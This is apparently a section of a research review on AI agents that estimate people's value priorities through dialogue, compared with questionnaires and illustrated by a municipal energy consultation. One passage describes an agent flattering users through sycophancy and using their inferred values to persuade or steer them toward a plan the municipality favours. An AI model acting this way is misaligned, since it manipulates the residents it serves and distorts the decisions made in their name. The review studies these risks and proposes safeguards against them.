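Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, built a system that puts part of this process into practice for office work. A "manager" agent asks a stakeholder a few clarifying questions about a task, such as writing a report or filling in a spreadsheet. It then turns the answers into a rubric, a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. Other AI agents do the work with the rubric as guidance, and the system scores each result as

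score = Σ weight × how well the result meets the criterion, summed over all criteria.

For the participant's solar park, a rubric might give a weight of 0.5 to "the village council must approve any change to the site", 0.3 to "neighbouring villages can buy shares" and 0.2 to "household bills fall". These criteria are easier to check than abstract values, and she can read them and change the weights without retraining the system. But they describe only one project, so an agent couldn't tell from them how she would rank self-determination and cooperation when the municipality discusses storage.

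Masters and colleagues trained the manager in two stages. It first learned from artificial dialogues that ended in good rubrics. It then wrote several rubrics for each task and learned to prefer those that led to better results, with a penalty for computing costs and for questions:

cost of questions = log(1 + 0.1 × easy + 0.5 × medium + hard) / log 16.

"Easy", "medium" and "hard" stand for the number of questions of each kind. The first hard question adds 0.25 to the total and the second only another 0.15, so each extra question adds less than the last. The reverse is probably true for people, who skip more questions as a long survey goes on.

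The researchers tested the system on 44 new tasks. When the manager picked the best of eight attempts at each task, the average score was 0.58 without a rubric, 0.68 with a rubric after the first stage of training and 0.74 after the second. With a rubric written by experts, which the researchers also used to define the stakeholder's preferences, the average was 0.81. With only one attempt per task, the fully trained manager gained much less, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.58.

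It is hard to tell how much of this came from asking questions. An untrained manager that asked no questions scored 0.80 out of 1 on how well its rubric ranked the attempts. The manager that held a dialogue scored 0.81 after the first stage of training and 0.87 after the second. The comparison changes both the training and the dialogue, so the dialogue may have contributed very little.

The stakeholder was also a simulation with fixed preferences, which the manager could misunderstand but not change. Masters and colleagues assume that a person has a complete and consistent order of preferences and that the system should approximate it. The Bayesian update above makes a similar assumption, which may be wrong for human values.

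### Is there a ranking to estimate?

Doctoral candidates at Delft submit their dissertations with a list of short propositions that must be open to attack as well as defence. Liscio's first proposition is that value preferences "are constructed at the time of the decision-making". On this view, the participant formed her ranking of cooperation, self-determination and cost when the survey asked for it, from whatever came to mind, rather than arriving with one. A different question might have brought other things to mind.

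The proposition fits the evidence that people's priorities shift with the situation and sometimes people answer the same question differently. But it is incomplete, because general value rankings in the Dutch panel were fairly stable. Most plausibly, people have fairly stable leanings and work out the details when they need them. For example, someone may know that she cares about local control but never have considered how much money she would give up for it.

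If a person forms part of her ranking during the conversation, the agent can't estimate that part the way it would estimate her height, which exists before anyone measures it and isn't changed by measuring. The agent can still usefully estimate the ranking she would settle on after thinking about the decision under fair conditions. At a minimum, the estimate shouldn't depend on how the agent asked, so she should reach about the same ranking if the agent had named the values in the opposite order or started from a different guess.

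A changed answer is therefore not necessarily an error. Liscio and colleagues hope that seeing an estimate of their values will make participants reflect, and they cite research in which such reflection changed people's perspectives. If a participant says, "I hadn't thought about who would pay for repairs," and moves cost up, the dialogue has helped her, but if she moves it up because the agent mentioned cost three times, the agent has steered her. The two rankings would look identical, which is another reason to record the questions as well as the result.

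Arzberger and colleagues go further and argue that people and AI systems should work out together which values matter and how to act on them. This describes the situation accurately, but the two sides are not equal. The agent chooses the topics, the wording and when to summarise, and the municipality that runs it may want residents to support a particular plan.

### Rewriting a leading question

Siebert and colleagues' diagram of how their system might work includes a sample question. A user prefers choice A to choice B and explains that A gives better privacy. The agent replies, "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?"

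The question is short, reveals the estimate, and gives the user a chance to object. But the user never mentioned social recognition, so the agent has inferred its lower rank from silence. The question also leaves out the context. The same paper describes Alice, who values online privacy but may put social recognition first when she shares a photo of her conference presentation. She could truthfully answer "yes" about most of her life and "no" about that photo. And the question gives her no way to say that the two values matter equally or that she can't compare them.

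Its most serious fault is that it presents one order as a fact and asks the user to confirm it. Survey researchers use the term acquiescence, or agreement bias, for the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Suppose the agent considers it 60% likely that privacy comes first, 95% of people who put privacy first say "yes", and some of the others say "yes" too.

| Share of the others who say "yes" anyway | Privacy comes first, after a "yes" | Privacy comes first, after a "no" |
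|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 8% |
| 40% | 78% | 11% |

An agent that assumes 10% when the real share is 40% will be much too confident after a "yes". Its interpretation of a "no" will be nearly right, because someone who contradicts the agent probably means it. If a designer keeps this kind of question, the agent should give much less weight to agreement than to disagreement.

The 40% figure is invented, but people do accept false accounts of their own opinions, as most participants did in the choice-blindness experiment in the park. Those participants were looking at their own survey forms, which may be harder to doubt than an agent's guess. But many residents will assume that a computer has analysed their answers correctly.

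A municipality could measure the effect of its own wording by randomly splitting residents into two groups and showing each group one of two opposite statements. Suppose 60% of one group agree that self-determination matters more to them than cooperation, and 55% of the other group agree that cooperation matters more. These add up to 115%, and the statements contradict each other, so apart from chance differences between the groups, at least 15% of people must be agreeing with whichever statement they read.

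A better version of the privacy question would be:

*"You chose A and said that it gives you better privacy. Did it matter to you in this choice whether other people would see and appreciate what you share? If so, how did you weigh that against privacy?"*

The agent should first repeat what the user said and ask whether the second value was relevant to the choice she made. It should offer possible answers only if she says that both values mattered: privacy mattered more, recognition mattered more, they mattered about equally, or she can't say. The agent should vary which value it names first. When it later shows her the ranking, "What would you change?" is a better question than "Is that correct?" because it suggests that corrections are normal.

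### When the agent agrees too readily, or argues too well

Language models also tend to go along with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In a conversation about values, this can combine with the user's own agreement bias. For example, the agent suggests that self-determination is what really matters to the participant, and she says, "I suppose so." The agent replies that local control is indeed very important, and she now sounds more certain. The transcript then contains two apparent confirmations of an idea that came from the agent.

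To make this less likely, the agent can acknowledge answers without praising them ("Thanks, I've noted that"). One model can also conduct the conversation while a second, which doesn't know the current estimate, labels the answers. The agent should count a statement as new evidence only if the participant adds something of her own, such as a reason, an example or an exception, so "I suppose so" would barely change the probabilities.

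Sycophancy can also distort the revision. If the participant complains that cost is too low in her ranking, an agreeable agent may move it to the top when she only wanted it above leadership. The agent should restate the change she asked for and make only that one.

A more worrying possibility is that the agent uses what it has learned to persuade her. Another of Liscio's propositions is that an AI system's recommendation is more persuasive when it comes with an explanation based on values. If that is right, an accurate ranking of someone's values can also be used to persuade them. A municipality that wants a large shared solar park could describe it to this participant as a way for her village to take control of its energy, and to her neighbour as a bargain.

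Chen and colleagues hope that open dialogue will reduce the risk of manipulation, because manipulation interferes with people's decisions covertly, whereas a conversation engages with them directly. This argument is only partly convincing, because the participant sees only what the agent writes to her, not the questions it decided not to ask or the version of the plan it showed to somebody else.

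Residents are probably best protected if the agent that asks about values does not recommend a plan and whoever promotes the plan has no access to individual rankings. The municipality can also test for steering by having the agent start from a randomly chosen first guess with some residents. If those who began with "self-determination first" are clearly more likely to finish with it than those who began with "cooperation first", the guess has influenced the result.

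### Misreporting, privacy and consent

The person can also influence the agent. Liscio and colleagues point out that people may misreport their values or deliberately mislead their agents. A resident who wants to stop a wind farm near her house may say she cares about the landscape when she mainly fears that the price of her house will fall. The agent cannot detect this by checking her answers for consistency if she is careful to keep them consistent.

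The damage a false answer does depends on how the municipality combines the rankings. Suppose five residents all put nature second, but one reports it as fifth. If the municipality takes the median, nature stays second. If it keeps the combined ranking as close as possible to the most dissatisfied person, nature moves to 3.5, halfway between second and fifth. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single misreport can matter this much under rules designed to protect minorities. They call for procedures that reward truthful answers and for tests of how the system performs with different numbers of dishonest participants. A municipality could start by recalculating the result with each participant left out in turn. If removing one person changes the outcome, somebody should look at that case before the municipality acts on the result.

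Privacy is harder to protect in a dialogue than in a questionnaire, because people reveal more when they explain themselves. A participant's reasons might disclose her income, her politics or a quarrel with a neighbour. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization*, van der Veek (2026) warns that companies offering language models over the internet could build profiles of people's values. Van der Veek tested three models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Agreement with human coders was strong on which values appeared in transcripts (a kappa of at least 0.808), but mixed on the ranking and importance of those values.

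This suggests that a model running on the municipality's own computers can label the values, so that the conversation is not sent elsewhere, while the participant confirms the ranking herself. The detailed record of changes is also a privacy risk. The agent could give her a copy, delete its own when the period for objections ends, and keep only the ranking she approved.

Chen and colleagues suspect that people have to trade privacy against accuracy and effort. Participants in their focus groups often asked why the agent didn't just learn from their behaviour, but some also disliked the idea of being tracked. An agent that neither watches people nor asks them questions will rarely estimate their priorities correctly. Participants' preferences differed, so an agent could let people choose between answering a few questions for a rough estimate and answering more for a better one.

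Liscio and colleagues hold that stakeholders must agree to having their values inferred and be able to dispute the results. They also favour a broader idea of consent, drawn from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, which considers whether an action fits a person's values as well as whether she permitted it. This would let a resident object that a plan violates her priorities even though she gave permission at the start. But a municipality could abuse the idea by claiming that it knows her values and need not ask her.

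To prevent this, the agent should explain before the first question who will see the ranking and which decision it is for, and it should ask again before anyone uses the ranking for something else. The participant should be able to skip a question, withdraw her ranking or speak to a person about it. If she refuses to take part, the municipality should record that she gave no answer and should not substitute a model's guess based on her neighbours' answers.

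## Testing whether dialogue beats a one-time questionnaire

A one-time questionnaire costs little and takes a few minutes. An agent that questions people for 15 minutes is worth the extra effort only if it estimates their priorities better than the questionnaire does. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments with AI interviewers and from two small studies of chatbots that model what a person values.

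### What questionnaires do well

A questionnaire is reliable if, among other things, people answer items about the same value consistently. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when the items agree perfectly. For *k* items whose answers correlate at *r* on average, it is roughly

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, gave 20 people Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values. The median Cronbach's alpha was 0.72, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.46 between items for the same value. Alpha ranged from 0.18 for forming one's own ideas to 0.88 for excitement and novelty. These figures are rough because the sample was small.

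With the same correlation, two items per value would give an alpha of 0.63, and a single item only 0.46. Asking several items about each value is therefore enough to make a questionnaire more reliable. The participant in the running example mentioned cooperation only once, so an estimate based on that sentence doesn't have this added reliability.

People's answers also stay fairly stable over time, as they did in Italy during the pandemic, although the adolescents who repeated Daniel's questionnaire answered less consistently.

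Fixed questions also make people easier to compare. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) argues for interviews but grants that standardised surveys are cheap, allow large samples and let researchers compare groups, countries and years. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), for example, uses 57-item profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans. People who fill in a form alone also have no interviewer to please. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) notes that human interviewers can bring out socially desirable answers, and a chatbot might do the same.

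People's answers to identical questions aren't always comparable. One of Yun and colleagues' participants said that Koreans "always pick something in the middle". Subtracting each person's mean leaves such a respondent's scores bunched together, which distorts comparisons of how strongly people hold a value. The bunching matters less for ranking that person's values, because the order stays the same. Another participant hesitated over an item about a secure and stable country because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican, and a fixed form gave her no way to explain this.

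### What dialogue should add

Each kind of question in Liscio's proposal should improve the estimate in its own way, so each needs its own test.

| What the agent does | Result that would show a gain |
|---|---|
| Asks how priorities depend on context | The estimate predicts choices about a new kind of project better than a single ranking does |
| Asks how far choices should outweigh justifications | When the two conflict, following the person's answer predicts her later decisions better than always trusting her justifications |
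| Asks for more reasons where a preference is undefined | Pairs of values that the agent has settled keep their order when she answers again weeks later |
| Lets her correct the ranking | Weeks later, she prefers the corrected ranking to the original without knowing which is which |

Longer answers or fewer ties would not be enough to show that dialogue beats a one-time questionnaire. An agent can always get rid of ties by pressing people until they name a value.

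### AI interviewers compared with fixed surveys

Barari and colleagues randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to a fixed web survey or to one of two versions with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and the person's job. In one version, the chatbot asked people to say more about their answers. In the other, it sorted each answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. The chatbot asked at most one follow-up per question.

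When the chatbot asked people to say more, their answers about the country's problems and the economy became more specific and contained more reasons. The answers did not become more complete, and the added words were similar to those everyone else used. This is only mildly encouraging for an agent meant to learn what distinguishes one resident from another, since people may just be adding widely shared concerns.

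The follow-ups also had drawbacks. The average conversation with requests for detail lasted six minutes, compared with three for the fixed survey, and people rated it slightly worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction. Of those who started the fixed survey, 43 (7%) dropped out, compared with 88 (13%) for one chatbot version. The paper is inconsistent about which version. It attributes the 88 to the category checks, but elsewhere reports that requests for detail raised the dropout rate and category checks did not.

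The category checks measure how readily people agree with a chatbot. Across five questions, respondents accepted 95% of the chatbot's categories on average, while human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 75%. If the coders were always right, more than three-quarters of the people who saw a wrong category accepted it. The true share is probably lower, because respondents know better than coders what they meant, but the result still supports giving a "yes" less weight than a "no".

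Wuttke and colleagues tried longer conversations in Germany in 2025, with an AI interviewer asking people about migration before they filled in a standardised survey. The researchers could match complete records from both for 571 people, who found the interview more engaging and said it captured their views much better. Many still preferred the survey for next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typed answers also became shorter after about the tenth exchange.

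Everyone did the interview first, and the researchers randomised only whether people spoke, typed or chose between the two, so this was not a randomised comparison with a survey. The ratings also leave out many of the 1,039 people assigned to the interviews. The researchers lost about a quarter because people had to copy an identification number by hand, and others because they didn't finish.

The interviews did contain information that the survey lacked. Supporters of the Social Democrats and of the liberal FDP gave fairly similar answers on an 11-point immigration scale (5.2 and 6.6), but social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said and 9% of what the FDP's supporters said. An agent could use such differences when estimating priorities, but the study doesn't show that this would make its estimate for any one person more accurate.

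A human interviewer may not do better than an AI system. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert interviewer. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI system asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text. Neither group answered a fixed survey, so the study doesn't test whether dialogue works better than a questionnaire.

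### Values drawn from casual conversation

Yun and colleagues tested whether an AI system could learn people's values without asking about them. Their 20 participants, all in their twenties, chatted with "Day", a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for an average of 3.3 hours spread over about three and a half weeks. The researchers instructed Day to act as a curious friend and told it nothing about values. A language model then read the chats and predicted how each person would answer the 57-item questionnaire.

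Its answers matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two random picks from 1 to 6 would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Agreement was weak after correcting for chance. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, averaged about 0.25 over the 19 values and ranged from 0.01 to 0.48. The correlation across values was higher, at about 0.58, but this may partly reflect priorities that most people share.

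The participants also compared a chart of their questionnaire scores with a chart based on their chats, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire chart and five preferred the chat chart. Some of the five had misread questionnaire items, and one had found many items ambiguous, so letting participants briefly ask what an item meant might have improved the questionnaire too.

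Many of the model's errors came from assuming that people did not care about things they had not mentioned. It scored one man's concern for national security at 2 out of 6 because the subject had never come up, but he had rated it 5. It concluded that another participant did not care about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. The study does show that more conversation doesn't make up for failing to ask the right questions. But it is a poor guide to how well interactive estimation would work, because an agent that could ask "Does that matter to you?" would avoid some of these mistakes.

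In another part of the study, a language model answered questions on each participant's behalf, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them from 1 to 6. One version used the chat history and another used only the questionnaire scores.

| Question | From chats | From questionnaire scores |
|---|---|---|
| Does community or individual freedom matter more? | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| What do the wealthy owe society? | 4.80 | 4.85 |
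| Questions participants wrote themselves | 4.83 | 4.62 |

The chats had at most a small advantage over the questionnaire, and some of it probably came from the model copying how people wrote. A questionnaire of about 20 minutes gave the model nearly as much useful information as several hours of chat.

### A dialogue that asks people to reflect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built something closer to Liscio's agent. Their system learns what one person means by a value such as respect, in five steps:

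1. Software groups possible scenes by similarity and shows the person a typical scene from each group.
2. The person says whether a character in the scene behaves respectfully, and why.
3. A language model suggests which features she seems to rely on and which others she might consider, and she says whether they matter.
4. The system asks her about the scene it is least sure of. Its uncertainty is 1 − |*p* − *q*|, where *p* is the probability it gives to "respectful" and *q* the probability it gives to "disrespectful".
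5. The model reads the whole conversation and judges new scenes as she would.

In one study, 21 people judged a character picking apples in a small orchard shared with others. In another, nine people decided whether a driverless car should swerve in dilemmas where somebody would be harmed. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 scenes, and Blair and colleagues measured how well each method predicted the labels. They compared the full dialogue with a version that used the examples and explanations but left out the reflection. They also trained a small neural network for each person on 30 of that person's labels, without any text.

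| Method | Orchard (balanced accuracy) | Driverless car (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |

Reflection helped in both studies, though with nine people the gain in the second could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. It is less clear that dialogue is a good use of time. The dialogues took 16 and 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels, judging by people's labelling speed, took about eight minutes in the orchard study and seven in the car study. Labelling more scenes was therefore a much better use of time in the car study, but dialogue was better for respect in the orchard study, where people disagreed more. The system used GPT-3.5, which is old and weak by late-2026 standards, so a newer model would probably learn more from the dialogue.

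Some of the full method's advantage may also come from predicting views that it had helped to form. People labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, and in interviews several said that the system's suggestions had made them rethink what respect meant. The full method had access to that dialogue when it predicted their labels.

The system also asks only some of Liscio's questions. It asks people for their reasons and about features that might matter, but not how much more their choices should count than their justifications. It also models one value at a time rather than a ranking of several. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no system that asks all three kinds of question, but the search was too narrow to rule one out.

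### Why there is no answer key

To score these methods properly, a researcher would need each person's true ranking, which nobody has. The same behaviour can fit different goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, and people may work out part of their ranking while they answer. The questionnaire's results can't stand in for the true ranking, because the questionnaire is one of the methods being tested. If a dialogue corrected something that a participant had misread on the questionnaire, scoring the dialogue against the questionnaire would count the correction as an error.

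Researchers therefore have to use indirect measures. An obvious one is whether people endorse the result, since a municipality will act on the ranking in their name. But people can endorse a wrong estimate because the explanation is fluent. When the man with the low score for national security read the model's reasoning, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up his own answer because the reasoning sounded persuasive. People can also endorse a ranking because it seems to describe them, even if it would fit almost anyone.

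Outside judges are less easily swayed by flattery, but they have to guess, and the two evaluators of the energy survey often disagreed. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a deeper problem, that judges can share a stereotype of a value that people who hold it don't recognise. It tested two collections of texts that annotators or language models had labelled with values. If a text expresses benevolence, people who score high on benevolence should find it closer to their own thoughts than others do. People rated how close sampled texts were to their own thoughts, and the study compared these ratings with their questionnaire scores. Only 5% of the texts in one collection and 10% in the other fitted their labels. The test assumes the questionnaire is accurate, and noise would hide some real links between ratings and scores.

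Later choices are a better stand-in when a policy-maker wants to know how people will respond to actual plans. But they favour methods that learn from choices, and people don't always choose the same way twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes the kidney experiment behind Keswani and colleagues' doubts about active learning. In the larger of its two studies, each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeated comparisons harder to recognise.

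The 52 participants who answered enough questions gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on easy comparisons, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three comparisons that divided people. Only five people never changed an answer, and some were close to 50%, the lowest possible score. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. They changed their answers most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards.

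These figures imply a limit on how accurately any method can predict people's choices. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, an agent that knows that answer will predict 86% of her choices correctly. An agent that has seen her choose only once, and predicts the same choice again, will be right about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). So an estimate that predicts 75% of difficult choices may be quite good.

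Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. A perfectly consistent simulated person would have scored 89% rather than 100%, because 60 answers are too few to fit the model perfectly. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which may have affected the comparison, but the gap of five percentage points is surprisingly small.

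The remaining stand-in is stability, or whether a method gives the same ranking when the person repeats it. Stability is easy to measure, but a method can be stable without capturing anyone's priorities, for example by giving everyone the same ranking. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people, whose answers to repeated cases changed 6% to 20% of the time. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone and concluded that they also needed people's reasons. That is a good argument for dialogue, but it also means that a change between two tests is not necessarily a fault.

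None of these measures is enough alone. For a public consultation, the best main measure is probably how well a method predicts people's later choices. Endorsement and stability can help check how the method achieved its score.

### A trial that someone could run

A municipality about to choose between energy projects could randomly assign residents to three groups. All three would spend 15 minutes and end with a ranking of the same values, this time including fairness.

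| Group | What residents do |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rate several short portraits for each value, first for energy policy in general and then for a solar park and a wind farm |
| Survey | Divide points among options, choose between pairs of plans and write a reason for each choice |
| Dialogue | Complete a shorter version of the survey, answer the agent's three kinds of question and correct the ranking |

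The questionnaire should cover energy policy, because Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a general one would be too easy to beat. The same language model should interpret the written answers in both the survey and dialogue groups, so that any difference comes from the questions. The organisers should also keep the same model version throughout. When Wuttke and colleagues switched their interviewer from GPT-4o to GPT-5 during testing, it asked too many follow-up questions and lost focus, so they switched back.

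Equal time matters because people tend to rate longer surveys worse. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), the same AI interviewer gave a short survey and a long one, and people who took the short one rated the experience better. If the survey group stopped after five minutes, the dialogue might also win only because residents had told the agent more. The questionnaire's speed is still a real advantage, so the organisers could also check how much worse its ranking is after the first five minutes.

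Two weeks later, every resident would choose between 20 pairs of concrete plans. The dilemmas in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) are a useful model because in each one, two opposed values clearly favour different options. One pair might be a solar park that a village controls alone and a cheaper one that it shares. Half the pairs should concern a project that none of the groups discussed, such as a large battery, to test whether the questions about context helped. A few pairs should appear twice, so that the organisers can measure how consistent residents are and therefore how high a score is possible.

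The main outcome would be the share of these choices that each ranking predicts. Suppose the organisers want to detect an improvement from 65% to 70%, and that residents' scores have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.16² / 0.05² ≈ 160 people.

If half the residents don't come back, the organisers must recruit about 320 per group, or 960 in all. That is fewer than the 1,376 who answered the energy survey. People who quit partway should stay in the analysis, with their group's average ranking as their estimate. Otherwise the dialogue could look good just because impatient people left.

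At the same follow-up, each resident would see her own ranking and one that the same method produced for another resident, both without explanations, and pick the one that describes her better. This makes it harder for a vague or generally appealing ranking to pass. She would then repeat the original procedure, and the organisers would compare the Kemeny distance between her first and second rankings with the typical distance between two strangers' rankings.

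The trial also needs a check for influence, because even a neutral conversation can change people's priorities. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans thought through a dilemma, either with a chatbot that avoided recommending anything or with a fixed text. Afterwards, the chatbot users put 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight on personal interests on a six-point scale, though the difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Their opinions of the chatbot did not predict who had shifted, so asking residents whether they felt influenced would not be enough.

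Residents could instead fill in equivalent short forms about their values before the session, right after it and at the follow-up. In the dialogue group, the agent would also start from randomly chosen first guesses.

A tie would count against dialogue, since a questionnaire is cheaper to run and easier to check. So would any of these results:

- The dialogue predicts later choices no better than the survey, even for the new kind of project. Residents would then do better to make and explain more choices.
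- Its rankings match what people say straight after the session but not what they choose two weeks later, which would suggest that the agent had captured a passing mood or created one.
- Residents' final rankings depend on the agent's randomly chosen first guess.
- People recognise their own rankings more often than in the other groups, but the rankings predict their choices no better. The agent may have become good at describing people in terms they like.
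- The agent settles many undefined preferences, but those pairs reverse at the retest about half the time, as they would if people had answered only to satisfy it.
- The advantage disappears once the analysis includes everyone who quit.

Even if dialogue beats the one-time questionnaire, the conversation itself may not be necessary. *VISTA* (2026) describes a questionnaire that adapts to each person without any conversation. It picks each new question according to how much the answer should help predict the person's other answers, and stops when little remains to learn. If the organisers have the resources for a fourth group, they should give it a questionnaire of this kind. If that group did as well as the dialogue group, the gain would come from choosing questions carefully, and a municipality could get it without asking residents to talk to an agent.
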